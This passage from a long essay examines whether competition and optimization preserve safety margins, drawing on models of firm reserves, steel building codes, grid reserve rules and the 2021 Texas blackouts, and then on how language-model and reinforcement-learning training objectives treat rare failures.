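Such firms still have to raise money, and investors may prefer the maximizers. According to Dutta and Radner, such a firm can attract investors if the rate of return they can get elsewhere is lower than the most a firm could offer, because its founder then has some income to spare. The founder can follow the maximizer's payout schedule, give investors their full market return, and leave the rest in the firm. When the maximizer's reserve runs out, this firm still has the founder's share and can switch to small, steady payouts.

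If the market rate equals the highest return that any firm can offer, founders have nothing left to keep in reserve. Only firms that maximize returns then get funding, and all such firms eventually fail. So intense competition for capital can remove the reserves that would have let some firms survive.

Dutta and Radner's second result applies when new firms keep arriving. If some of the funded firms in each group can survive forever, the number of permanent survivors keeps rising. The number of maximizers levels off because old ones fail about as fast as new ones start. Eventually, almost none of the firms in existence are maximizers.

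Permanent survivors can take a very long time to match the number of maximizers. Suppose 100 maximizers and one permanent survivor start each year. With a discount rate of 10%, there will be about 2,750 maximizers at any time, so the permanent survivors will need 2,750 years to match them. With a discount rate of 2%, they will need about 89,000 years. If ten permanent survivors start each year instead of one, they will need 275 years at the 10% rate. The theorem refutes the idea that competition must leave only maximizers, but it gives little reason to expect cautious firms to dominate within a century.

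Counting firms can also be misleading. Dutta and Radner mention a related model of product markets in which most firms eventually follow survival strategies, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### Results more favourable to profit maximizers

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reach a conclusion closer to Friedman's. In their model, firms can't borrow or sell shares, so they buy inputs with money retained from earlier sales. Profitable firms have more to reinvest. Under reasonable conditions, a profit-maximizing firm drives out a less profitable one whose owner is equally patient.

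Patience matters too, because an owner's survival depends on the gross return on investment multiplied by the weight the owner gives to next year relative to this year. For an owner who weights next year at 95% and earns 5%, the product is 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. For one who weights it at 98% and earns only 2%, it is 0.98 × 1.02 = 0.9996. If these figures persisted, the second owner would save more and eventually drive out the first, despite the lower return.

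Blume and Easley's 2002 model has no uncertainty, so its result is consistent with Dutta and Radner's. Firms in the model never face bad years and have no use for a reserve, so it can't show whether competition would preserve reserves. The model also only partly supports the idea that competition leads to efficiency, because growing firms change prices, and the new prices can make other firms more profitable. The economy may then cycle indefinitely.

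Adding a capital market weakens the case that selection favors profit-maximizing firms. If all investors judge firms correctly, none of them funds a firm that doesn't maximize profit, so selection has nothing to remove. If some judge wrongly, they may keep funding such firms, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples these investors grow richer.

Dutta and Radner consider other ways maximizers might survive. Investors could refinance a firm whose reserve has run out. A maximizer would then need repeated rescues, and if each cost more than the last, closing the firm would eventually be the better choice. Competitors could also copy the most productive technology. If they could copy it instantly and without limit, only maximizers would get funding. If copying took any time, some founders would still have income to spare and could keep a larger reserve.

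Takeovers are a bigger threat to cautious firms. Suppose a firm in the worked example holds a reserve of 12.2, and a buyer discounts at 10%. The firm is worth about 11.7 to that buyer if it keeps its cautious policy, but 16.5 if the buyer immediately pays out 6.5 and runs it with the smaller reserve. The takeover is profitable if it costs less than 4.8, or nearly five years' mean earnings. Dutta and Radner point out that takeovers can be expensive, partly because a firm may lose the skills of its existing managers. At intermediate costs, the threat would limit excess reserves without eliminating them.

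### Firms fail, but they copy themselves badly

Alchian compared imitation, innovation and positive profits to heredity, mutation and natural selection. This comparison is weakest on heredity. Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, but a company spun off from a corporation may have little in common with its parent and lack whatever made the parent successful. As evidence, Branwen cites the large, persistent differences in efficiency between firms. If the best firms could clone themselves, their copies should have taken over one industry after another.

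Poor copying helps explain Dutta and Radner's second result. In the worked example, the firm with a 10% discount rate pays out an average of about 33 years' mean earnings before it fails. If starting a firm takes only a reserve of 5.7 years' mean earnings, that is enough to start almost six more. If payouts from maximizers funded faithful copies, and the copies didn't all fail together, maximizers might outnumber the permanent survivors indefinitely, even though each maximizer eventually fails. But Dutta and Radner assume that the same mix of firms enters in every period, however much earlier firms paid out. Their cautious firms therefore win partly because successful maximizers don't produce extra copies of themselves.

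Imitation is a poor substitute for heredity when the useful trait is a reserve held for emergencies. In Alchian's account, managers copy what successful firms visibly have in common. Between disasters, an electricity company that sold its spare transformer may be more profitable than one that kept it, so other managers will sell theirs too.

They may also copy firms that were only lucky. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and persistent random influences. If extreme influences are common enough, outstanding results come increasingly from luck, and selection can even work against the most skilled firms. The introduction also describes models in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and in which weaker strategies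 survive because they became established early.

Money compounds more faithfully than firms reproduce, so selection among investors may be closer to natural selection. An investor might repeatedly face a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the first loss leaves the investor with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, which maximizes the geometric mean growth of wealth, the investor stakes 20% of their wealth each time, and it grows by about 2% a round. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that markets select among investors' rules by a similar measure, the expected growth rate of each investor's share of total wealth.

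This kind of selection protects an investor's whole portfolio much more than it protects each firm in it. For someone who owns small stakes in a thousand firms, independent failures average out, much as independent accidents do in a large population. Such an investor can gain from pressing every firm to keep its reserve small. A shock that hits all the firms at once doesn't average out, and an investor can prepare for it only by judging its probability well. Blume and Easley report that when investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event, those with correct beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. But it is hard to form correct beliefs about a once-in-a-century disaster from a few decades of records.

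### When failure costs the decision-maker little

An animal's death ends its reproduction, but when a firm fails, its owners usually lose no more than they invested, because the law limits their liability for its debts. They may recover some of that money by selling the firm's assets, or receive money in a rescue.

Dutta and Radner show that the best policy still has a fixed maximum reserve if owners receive something at failure. In the constant-earnings case, if they receive $L$, the best reserve solves

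$$\frac{\lambda}{\theta}e^{-\theta b}-\frac{\theta}{\lambda}e^{\lambda b}=(\lambda+\theta)L.$$

A negative $L$ represents damage that the owners must pay for. With the same earnings as before and a discount rate of 10%, the formula gives these figures.

| What happens to the owners at failure | Best reserve | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| They pay 5 for damage to others | 6.7 | 47 years |
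| They receive and pay nothing | 5.7 | 28 years |
| They receive 5 | 4.0 | 9 years |
| They receive 10 | 0 | Immediate |

In the last row, the owners get as much from failure as the firm would be worth with a full reserve, so they have no reason to keep one. Avram and colleagues reach a similar result for their insurance company. If emergency money costs its owners no more than money from reserves, they do best to pay out all the reserves immediately and meet every claim with emergency loans. Keeping reserves is worthwhile only if emergency money costs more.

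Limited liability accounts for the difference between the first two rows. Suppose the firm is the electricity company, and its failure costs customers the equivalent of five years' mean earnings. The owners would keep a reserve of 6.7 if they had to compensate the customers, but they keep only 5.7 if they don't, so the company fails sooner. Each reserve is the best choice for the owners under its liability rule, but only the larger one reflects the customers' losses. This is one reason governments require some firms to hold minimum reserves.

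Managers may have less reason than owners to prepare for a rare disaster. Suppose the owners discount at 2%, and their manager earns a share of payouts and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. If the manager cares only about income from this job, he or she discounts future payouts at 12%, the sum of the two rates. The best reserve for the manager is then 5.1, compared with 12.2 for the owners. With the smaller reserve, the firm lasts 19 years on average instead of 893, and the manager has about a two-in-three chance of leaving before it fails.

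Owners could reduce this conflict by delaying part of the manager's pay or making it depend on the firm's survival after the manager leaves. But owners can also have short horizons if they can sell their shares to buyers who don't notice that the reserve has shrunk. Natural selection has no equivalent of a manager who leaves with a bonus before a disaster, because an animal can't leave its body.

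### Evidence on whether reserves last and whether they help

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) tested how people behave in a version of Dutta and Radner's problem. Participants withdrew earnings from a cash reserve that changed at random in nearly continuous time, and they risked bankruptcy if they withdrew too aggressively. In one treatment, the most profitable policy also gave a high chance of survival, and participants moved decisively towards it. In the other, profit and survival conflicted sharply, and participants persistently kept more cash than the most profitable policy required, even though this lowered their expected earnings.

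The participants seem to have kept extra cash because they wanted to avoid bankruptcy for its own sake. Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain their choice. Oprea (2014), in *Supplement to “Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”*, calculates that keeping extra cash made total earnings more variable than the most profitable policy would have, so someone who simply wanted a steadier income would not have done it.

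So people may keep a safety margin even when their pay doesn't reward it. Participants in the experiment cared about survival as well as earnings, though the payment rule counted only earnings. Managers of real firms may also care about survival, which could preserve some reserves without market selection. But an experiment on individual withdrawals can't show whether investors would keep funding such managers or a buyer would replace them.

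Survival among real organizations doesn't always indicate strength either. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* also describes Barnett's proposal that large organizations have institutional advantages that shield them from failure. Small survivors lack this protection, so they tend to be strong competitors. Barnett's evidence was consistent with the prediction that large survivors would put less competitive pressure on other organizations. A large firm that outlasts a crisis may therefore owe its survival to its position rather than its reserves.

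The financial crisis of 2008 and the supply disruptions of 2020 are useful for studying reserves because each hit many firms at once. To separate the effect of reserves from other advantages, a researcher would have to measure cash, stocks of parts and spare production capacity before the shock, and compare similar firms in the same industry. Profitable firms can build up cash more easily and are also less likely to fail, so a correlation between cash and survival could exaggerate the benefit of holding cash. The study would also have to include firms that closed and count rescued firms separately. Otherwise, a lean firm that survived on public money would look as safe as one that survived on its own reserves.

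Even evidence that reserves saved firms wouldn't establish that markets select for reserves. Suppose lean firms, which hold no reserves, grow 2% a year faster than cautious firms, which do, and a crisis comes every 12 years. Between crises, the lean firms gain about 27% on the cautious ones. If the crisis then closes 10% of the lean firms and 5% of the cautious ones, reserves have halved the failure rate, but the lean firms have still gained about 20% on the cautious ones over the whole cycle. For the cautious firms to gain on the lean ones instead, the crisis would have to close more than a quarter of the lean firms.

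## Safety margins that engineers and regulators write in

People can require a reserve even where competition would use it up. They can also prepare for things that have never happened. An engineer can design a bridge to hold a traffic jam of fully loaded lorries, even if no such jam has ever occurred. Natural selection can't do this because, as Nesse and colleagues note, it has no foresight.

People can also learn from accidents that almost happened, so aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes. By contrast, an animal that escapes a predator unharmed can leave as many offspring as if the predator had never come, so the escape has no effect on selection. Rival firms can agree on a common standard so that none of them gains by dropping a margin. But a written margin covers only the dangers its authors included.

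### Steel frames and the building code

Building codes require structures to carry more than their expected load. *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014) describes how the safety factor for steel in UK codes fell from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 in the current European code. Steel became more consistent and engineers got better at predicting its behaviour, so they needed less allowance for uncertainty. People can also lower a written margin to save scarce materials, as Britain did with its safety factors during the Second World War.

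A building code protects against the loads and types of failure it lists. It can't make the owner maintain the building, and it usually sets no upper limit on how much steel a designer may use.

Designers often use far more material than the required minimum. Allwood and Music (2024) report in *Material efficiency at the component level* that steel-framed commercial buildings in the UK contain on average 50% to 100% more steel than an already conservative code requires. They explain that steel is so cheap that adding more often costs less than spending extra time on design or manufacturing.

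The 100% figure comes from Moynihan and Allwood, who studied 23 building designs from leading UK firms. For each beam they calculated the *utilization*, the largest share of its permitted capacity that the design loads would use. The average for 10,130 beams was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. Although beams come in standard sizes, one building still averaged 0.9. Its engineer reported having enough time to design thoroughly and no late changes.

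Moynihan and Allwood mainly blame labour costs. In 1960 the labour to fabricate steel sections cost about as much as the steel, but by 1990 it cost nearly three times as much. Designers therefore choose a beam for the most heavily loaded position and repeat it where a lighter one would do. Construction Management reports that a tonne of structural steel might cost £600 to £700, about the same as a day of a design engineer's time. The beams in the study weighed about 280 kilograms on average, and raising their utilization to 0.9 would save about 100 kilograms each, worth about £65. An engineer would have to resize ten beams a day to pay for the work, and using many different sizes would also make construction harder.

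The 50% figure comes from *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 27 real buildings and found that 36% of the steel was unused. Dunant and colleagues doubt that this is because engineers repeat one beam size. Irregular buildings, where repetition should waste the most steel, were no less efficient than regular ones, and fabricators said that bulk discounts were small. Few beams had a utilization above 0.8, and Dunant and colleagues think engineers leave the remaining capacity unused because the client may change the requirements later.

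Both percentages are rough. If 36% of the steel is unused, the frame has about 56% more than it needs, and the earlier study's 46% implies about 85% more. In *Good early stage design decisions can halve embodied CO2*, Dunant, Drewniok and Orr (2021) estimate that more accurate sizing would save only 12% of the steel in frames, and that column layout and floor type matter more.

Designers try to keep down the total cost, which includes their own time. If removing this surplus would cost more in design work than it saved in steel, the surplus is a protected margin and not a counterexample to the margin claim, even though it uses resources, the code doesn't require it, and competition hasn't removed it. That protection depends on the cost of engineers' time, so the surplus may disappear as design gets cheaper. Automation could reduce the cost of both the original design and late changes, so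 the surplus should shrink whichever explanation is right.

In the buildings that Dunant and colleagues studied, average utilization was 0.76 where designers used software that modelled the whole frame and 0.64 where they apparently worked by hand. Much of the work is still manual, and *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) calls this a critical bottleneck, which AI agents could remove.

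Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, have AI agents produce a design, then use separate software to calculate the forces and check the result against the building code. The software lists each violation and its size, and the agents try again. In 44 test cases, this raised the share of designs that met the code from 56.8% to 98.6% and reduced material use by about 5.8%. If a design's safety score is too low, the agents are not allowed to make its parts smaller or use weaker material.

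Luo and colleagues compared this system with the same agents working without the feedback, not with human engineers, so we can't infer from the result how much of today's surplus AI would remove. The code check also covers only static loads. Extra steel might help in an explosion or if a later owner installs heavier equipment, but an optimizer could remove it and still pass the check.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

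Power grid operators follow the N−1 rule. If any one of the grid's N major components fails, such as a line, transformer or generator, the rest must keep working within their limits. To comply, operators leave some capacity unused in normal conditions.

The rule works well against independent breakdowns but much less well against breakdowns that share a cause. Suppose two lines are each out of service 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be out together for about 32 seconds a year. If half of each line's outage time comes from storms that disable both, they will be out together for more than four hours a year.

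A 2004 model applies a similar test to the shape of a whole network. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Complex Optimal Networks through Evolutionary Adaptation*, Venkatasubramanian, Katare and colleagues (2004) consider 30 members that must reach one another through 29 or 30 links. Efficiency, $E$, is higher when the average route is shorter. Robustness, $R$, measures how well the other members stay connected after the network loses its most important one. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues treat efficiency as short-term survival and robustness as long-term survival, and score each network by

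$$G = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)R,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term. A program then made random changes to a population of networks and favoured those with higher scores. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula and figures to show when each shape has the highest score of the five.

| Shape | Efficiency | Robustness | Best when *α* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with every member linked to one centre | 1.00 | 0 | Above 0.76 |
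| Ring of three hubs, with the others attached | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Ring of five hubs, with the others attached | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Ring of 15, each with one other attached | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Ring of all 30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Below 0.21 |

The best network is a star when only the short term counts and a ring when only the long term counts. A star becomes disconnected if its centre fails. The simulations produced the three-hub network at $\alpha = 0.8$, where a star would have scored slightly higher, so the program may not have found the best design.

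Venkatasubramanian and colleagues present this as a theory of both natural and engineered networks, but it fits engineering better, because the score penalizes a network for a failure that may never have happened. A single-failure test also misses a weakness in the ring, which survives the loss of any one member but splits into two disconnected groups of 14 if it loses two on opposite sides.

### Reserve targets and minimum bank capital

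Electricity planners also set a target for spare generating capacity. The *planning reserve margin* is

$$\frac{\text{expected capacity}-\text{peak demand}}{\text{peak demand}},$$

and a typical target is around 15%. A common standard behind such targets is that a shortage should force power cuts on no more than one day in ten years. This protects customers against hot or cold spells and ordinary breakdowns. But a count of days leaves out how bad each shortage is, so a day with a brief local cut counts as much as a day when millions of people have no heating. Planners can also underestimate the risk if they assume that power plants fail independently.

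Minimum capital rules give banks a similar safety margin. Under the international Basel III standards, a bank's common equity, roughly what shareholders would have left after the bank paid its debts, must be at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. Another 2.5% serves as a buffer, which a bank may draw on in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

These rules protect depositors and other creditors from losses, but only to the extent that the weights reflect the real risks. If mortgages have half the weight of business loans, a bank can lend twice as much on the same capital by switching to mortgages. Silicon Valley Bank comfortably met its capital requirements until it failed in 2023. Rising interest rates had greatly reduced the value of its bonds, but under the rules the bank didn't have to subtract most of that loss from its capital.

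A minimum reserve also doesn't necessarily make a firm last longer. In Dutta and Radner's model, an owner who discounts at 10% keeps a reserve of 5.7 years' mean earnings. If a regulator closes the firm when its reserve falls to 5 and uses that money to compensate customers, a reserve of 5 is as bad for the owner as an empty one, so the owner's best policy is to keep 5.7 on top of it. The firm then holds almost twice as much but still closes after 28 years on average. If the owner gets the 5 back at closure, the best policy is to keep only 4.0 above the minimum, and the firm closes after 9 years on average. In both cases there is money left to pay customers when the firm closes.

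### The Texas blackouts of February 2021

In February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest and caused blackouts. Investigators recommended better winter protection, but Utility Dive reports that this became voluntary guidance for plant owners. Rich Glick, who later chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), said in a FERC announcement that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on".

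Cold weather threatened the power supply in parts of the country again in 2014 and 2018. The worst event came in February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint report by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops grid reliability standards, found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states broke down, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, the main Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its highest winter demand on record. A reserve of 15% above that demand would have been only about 10,500 megawatts, and the same cold could have disabled the reserve plants too.

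The grid operator ordered 20,000 megawatts of blackouts to prevent a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the power cuts, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Frozen equipment caused 44.2% of the unplanned outages, and fuel problems caused another 31.4%, according to FERC (2021). Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas. Wells and processing equipment froze, and some gas facilities lost electricity, which further reduced the supply of gas to power plants.

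FERC estimated that a fairly simple safety margin, protecting four types of power plant component from ice, could have reduced the outages in Texas by 67%. People had recognized the danger ten years earlier and knew what to do about it, but this did little good because the protection was optional. Plant owners would have had to pay for it, while customers bore much of the harm when it was missing.

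### Rules and reserves since 2021

Texas passed a law in 2021 requiring power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for winter. NERC has since introduced mandatory cold-weather standards for generators in much of North America.

The grid has coped better since then. Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped prevent planned blackouts in early 2026. Storms differ, so the fall in outages doesn't show how much the rules helped. Even so, Patel (2026) reports in *Five Winters After Uri* that the system ran "very close to the edge" during one of that winter's storms.

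NERC's January 2026 long-term assessment found that 13 of 23 areas in North America face an elevated or high risk of electricity shortages within five years. High-risk areas either miss their reserve target or exceed NERC's limits for expected shortages, according to POWER Magazine. Utility Dive reports that these areas include Texas, much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, and parts of the Pacific Northwest. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts, or 24%, over ten years, mostly because of new data centres.

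In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, the consultants Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that the assessment may overstate the danger because it leaves out some power plants that are likely to be built, undervalues power from neighbouring regions and may overestimate demand.

The short-term outlook is better. Foley's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print* (2026) reports that NERC expected every area to have enough capacity for normal peak demand in summer 2026. Walton's *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (2026) reports that supplies have improved for the current winter, but that limits on pipelines and power lines could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather.

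### When a plant meets the rule only on paper

If a rule sets a minimum, an optimizer may treat it as the target and save money on whatever the rule doesn't measure. Steel designers don't do this yet, since few of their beams come close to the code's limit. But the Texas failure shows how far a written figure can be from real performance. Power plants had a stated design temperature, supposedly the lowest at which they could run, yet FERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated limit.

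Many of the units that froze could therefore have met a rule that required only a low enough stated temperature. Winter protection was voluntary, so this isn't evidence that owners cut corners to satisfy a rule, but it does suggest that such a rule would have left plenty of room to do so. Inspections and penalties for plants that fail in the cold would bring the objective closer to what customers need.

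Reserve targets have the same weakness if they count installed capacity rather than working capacity. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas plants. A utility that spends less on maintenance can keep the same capacity on its books while its usable reserve shrinks.

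Even a well-enforced rule may be based only on past conditions. NERC's cold-weather standard generally requires power plants to be protected down to a temperature that only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have fallen below, or about four hours per winter on average. Owners who protect their plants only to that temperature are relying on past weather, much as natural selection adapts organisms to past conditions. Regulators could require protection against colder weather than anyone has recorded, but they would have to decide how much colder and persuade someone to pay for it.

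## What training objectives do with failure and rare events

The developers of an AI system choose what its training rewards, so they can write a safety margin into the objective, much as engineers write one into a building code. If they don't, whether the trained system has a margin depends on how failures are counted in the objective, which differs greatly among the main objectives.

### Predicting a disaster and preventing one

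Language models first learn to predict text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave probability $q$ to the word that came next, its *logarithmic loss* is $-\ln q$. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. It is 0.7 for a word the model gave a 50% chance, 4.6 for 1%, and 13.8 for one in a million. The loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

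Log loss uses the same mathematics as geometric mean growth. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the model with the lowest average loss gave the highest geometric mean probability to what happened. A hypothetical plant lives where 90% of years are wet. Some of its seeds survive only in wet years and the others only in dry ones, and each surviving seed produces ten new seeds. The share of wet-year seeds then works like a forecaster's probability of a wet year.

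| Share of wet-year seeds, or forecast of a wet year | Forecaster's average loss | Plant's long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 6.3 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0 |

In every row, growth is $10\,e^{-\text{loss}}$. The plant and the forecaster both do best by matching the true frequency. A plant that makes only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year, and a forecaster who rules out dry years gets an infinite loss.

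The unlimited penalty applies only to events that occur in the training data. If the records cover 20 wet years and no dry one, a forecast of a 100% chance of a wet year gets a perfect score, and a forecast of 90% gets a worse one. The cautious forecaster is at a disadvantage, like the padded type before the first disaster. Language models never give a word a probability of exactly zero, and they can learn about droughts from other places, but their loss on those 20 years is still lower when they give drought less probability.

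Even when the data include disasters, logarithmic loss measures only how accurate the predictions are. If a model gives a blackout a 99% chance and it happens, the loss is about 0.01, however many people die as a result. The loss also doesn't depend on how much a mistake matters. Mispredicting a digit in a drug dose adds no more loss than mispredicting an adjective in a poem if the model gave the correct digit and the correct adjective the same probability.

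A model trained only to predict text can't improve its score by selling a spare electrical transformer or using up any other safety margin in the world, because its predictions don't change the text it has to predict. Such training doesn't protect those margins either. This changes when someone acts on the predictions or trains the model further on the results of its actions.

### What a fatal failure costs in reinforcement learning

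In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards. Training changes the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to raise its *expected return*, the probability-weighted average of total future reward. Developers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. A fatal failure reduces the return only by the discounted rewards the agent would still have earned.

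Suppose a safe policy earns 10 a step forever, while a risky one earns 11 a step but has a 0.1% chance of ending everything at each step. Their expected returns are

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{10}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{risky}}=\frac{11}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

More generally, a risk $p$ of ending at each step is worth taking if it raises the reward by more than a fraction $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The last column gives this threshold for a risk of 0.1%.

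| Discount factor *γ* | Safe policy | Risky policy | Extra reward that justifies the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 9.9% |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 5,503 | 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 | 10,001 | 1,000% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the risky policy is worth less than 0.1% more than the safe one, although it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. At 0.999, it is worth just over half as much as the safe one, although the danger is the same. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at each step that everything ends, so the risky policy's additional 0.1% chance matters little. The firm owner with a high discount rate kept a small reserve for the same reason.

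Developers can penalize failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty above 910 at the moment of failure would make the safe policy better. Without such a penalty, the agent loses nothing extra for damage it does to others as it fails, like an owner with limited liability. If every remaining step would bring a negative reward, failing early raises the return.

### When a longer horizon is not enough

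Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, argue that expected return can be the wrong objective for a single agent. They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

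This example is really about the horizon. If the robot makes $N$ trips, the direct route has an expected total of

$$8910\,(1-0.99^N),$$

and the safe route earns $80N$. From the 23rd trip on, the safe total is higher. Expected return does count the destruction of the robot, as long as the objective covers enough future trips.

The problem in their other example is harder to fix. An agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets a share of them on a fair coin. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. If it bets everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, its expected wealth is about 13,000 points and its typical wealth is about half a point. Betting everything maximizes expected wealth over any number of rounds, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. The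 geometric mean growth rate is highest, at about 0.6% a round, when the agent bets a quarter of its points each time.

Researchers trained an agent on this game with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm. The agent learned a less ruinous policy than betting everything but still lost points over time. Baumann and colleagues argue that averaging rewards over an unlimited future wouldn't solve the problem, because that method still takes an expected value.

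Expected return is a sensible objective for someone who runs thousands of robots, pools their earnings and can replace broken ones, as long as the robots fail independently. It is a poor objective for a single power grid, or for thousands of robots with the same flaw.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, propose an objective that combines expected return with an estimate of long-run growth. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weight on growth. They estimate growth by taking the $N$th root of the total reward over a window of $N$ steps. The method outperformed a standard method in simulations such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and it learned to win the coin game.

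But a zero reward lowers this estimate much less than it lowers a true geometric mean. Five rewards of 10 add up to 50, whose fifth root is 2.19. If one of them falls to zero, the total is 40 and its fifth root is 2.09, while the geometric mean drops from 10 to zero. The method could therefore still favour a policy with occasional disastrous steps.

Baumann and colleagues review two other remedies. One transforms the agent's returns so that their average reflects the growth a single agent experiences, and the other makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. Researchers have tried all three remedies only in fairly simple environments, and how discounting fits into the theory is still unresolved.

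### Resets and events too rare to sample

When a simulated agent dies, the program usually restarts it and keeps what it learned in its weights, so one agent can learn from thousands of deaths. Developers can therefore teach it about dangers that would be unacceptable to explore in the real world. An animal can't learn from its own death, and its species adapts only through the survivors.

They also make episode length part of the objective. Suppose the agent with the risky and safe policies trains in episodes of 100 steps, without discounting. The risky policy earns an average of 1,047 per episode and the safe one 1,000, so training favours the risky one. If the agent then follows the risky policy for 10,000 steps without resets, it has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting to the end.

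*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) presents an unusual agent whose death is final and contrasts it with earlier designs. A robot called Reachy has internal levels of hunger, thirst and curiosity, but it keeps operating when they are depleted. Language agents that play the game *Among Us* can kill one another or vote one another out, but only as moves in the game. In another system, agents die permanently and new agents inherit records of what happened to them. This last system is closest to ordinary training, where the knowledge remains after the failure.

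An event can also be too rare to appear in training. If a storm hits one episode in a million and training runs for 100,000 episodes, the agent has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. Any reserve that helps only in that storm then looks like waste. If the storm does appear once, it affects only one update among many, and later calm episodes can undo what the agent learned from it.

Developers can correct for this by simulating the storm in one episode out of ten, then counting each stormy episode at a hundred-thousandth of its normal weight to keep the expected return accurate. Natural selection can't do this, because it can't adapt a population to a flood that hasn't happened. But developers have to think of the storm first, and the reweighting gives it only the weight of its probability times the loss it causes. Without the reweighting, the agent prepares for a world with far more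 storms, which is one way to build in a safety margin.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Averages can hide rare harm even when the training data include it. Many developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers and limit how harmful the answers may be on average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that very safe answers can then offset a few severely harmful ones. Their objective uses *conditional value at risk*, which averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

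Suppose model A scores 10 on 99% of its answers and −50 on the remaining 1%, while model B always scores 9.

| | Average of all answers | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.4 | −2 | −50 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ordinary training would select A, while training on the worst 5% would select B. Earlier methods fixed $\alpha$ during training. Liu and colleagues trained a single model whose users can choose $\alpha$ when they run it, so they can ask for more caution with medical advice than with fiction. It performed about as well as separate models trained with a fixed $\alpha$ each. The team tested language models with up to 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

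The method only moves the problem to rarer failures. If model A gives the −50 answer once in 10,000 times, the average of its worst 1% is 9.4, and A again scores higher than B. The training program also has to sample the −50 answer to learn from it.

The formula takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts in the ordinary way. A prompt that appears once in 100,000 conversations therefore gets only a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, even if the model always answers it dangerously. As a result, the objective guards much better against bad answers that the model samples by chance than against a rare situation in which the model always fails.

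For some tasks, developers want more risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with the objective

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is near zero, this is the ordinary average. A large positive $\beta$ moves it towards the best outcome and a large negative $\beta$ towards the worst. Take a method that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5, but the formula values it at 0.83 when $\beta$ is 4 and at 0.17 when $\beta$ is −4. An agent that could get a certain 0.6 instead would refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second.

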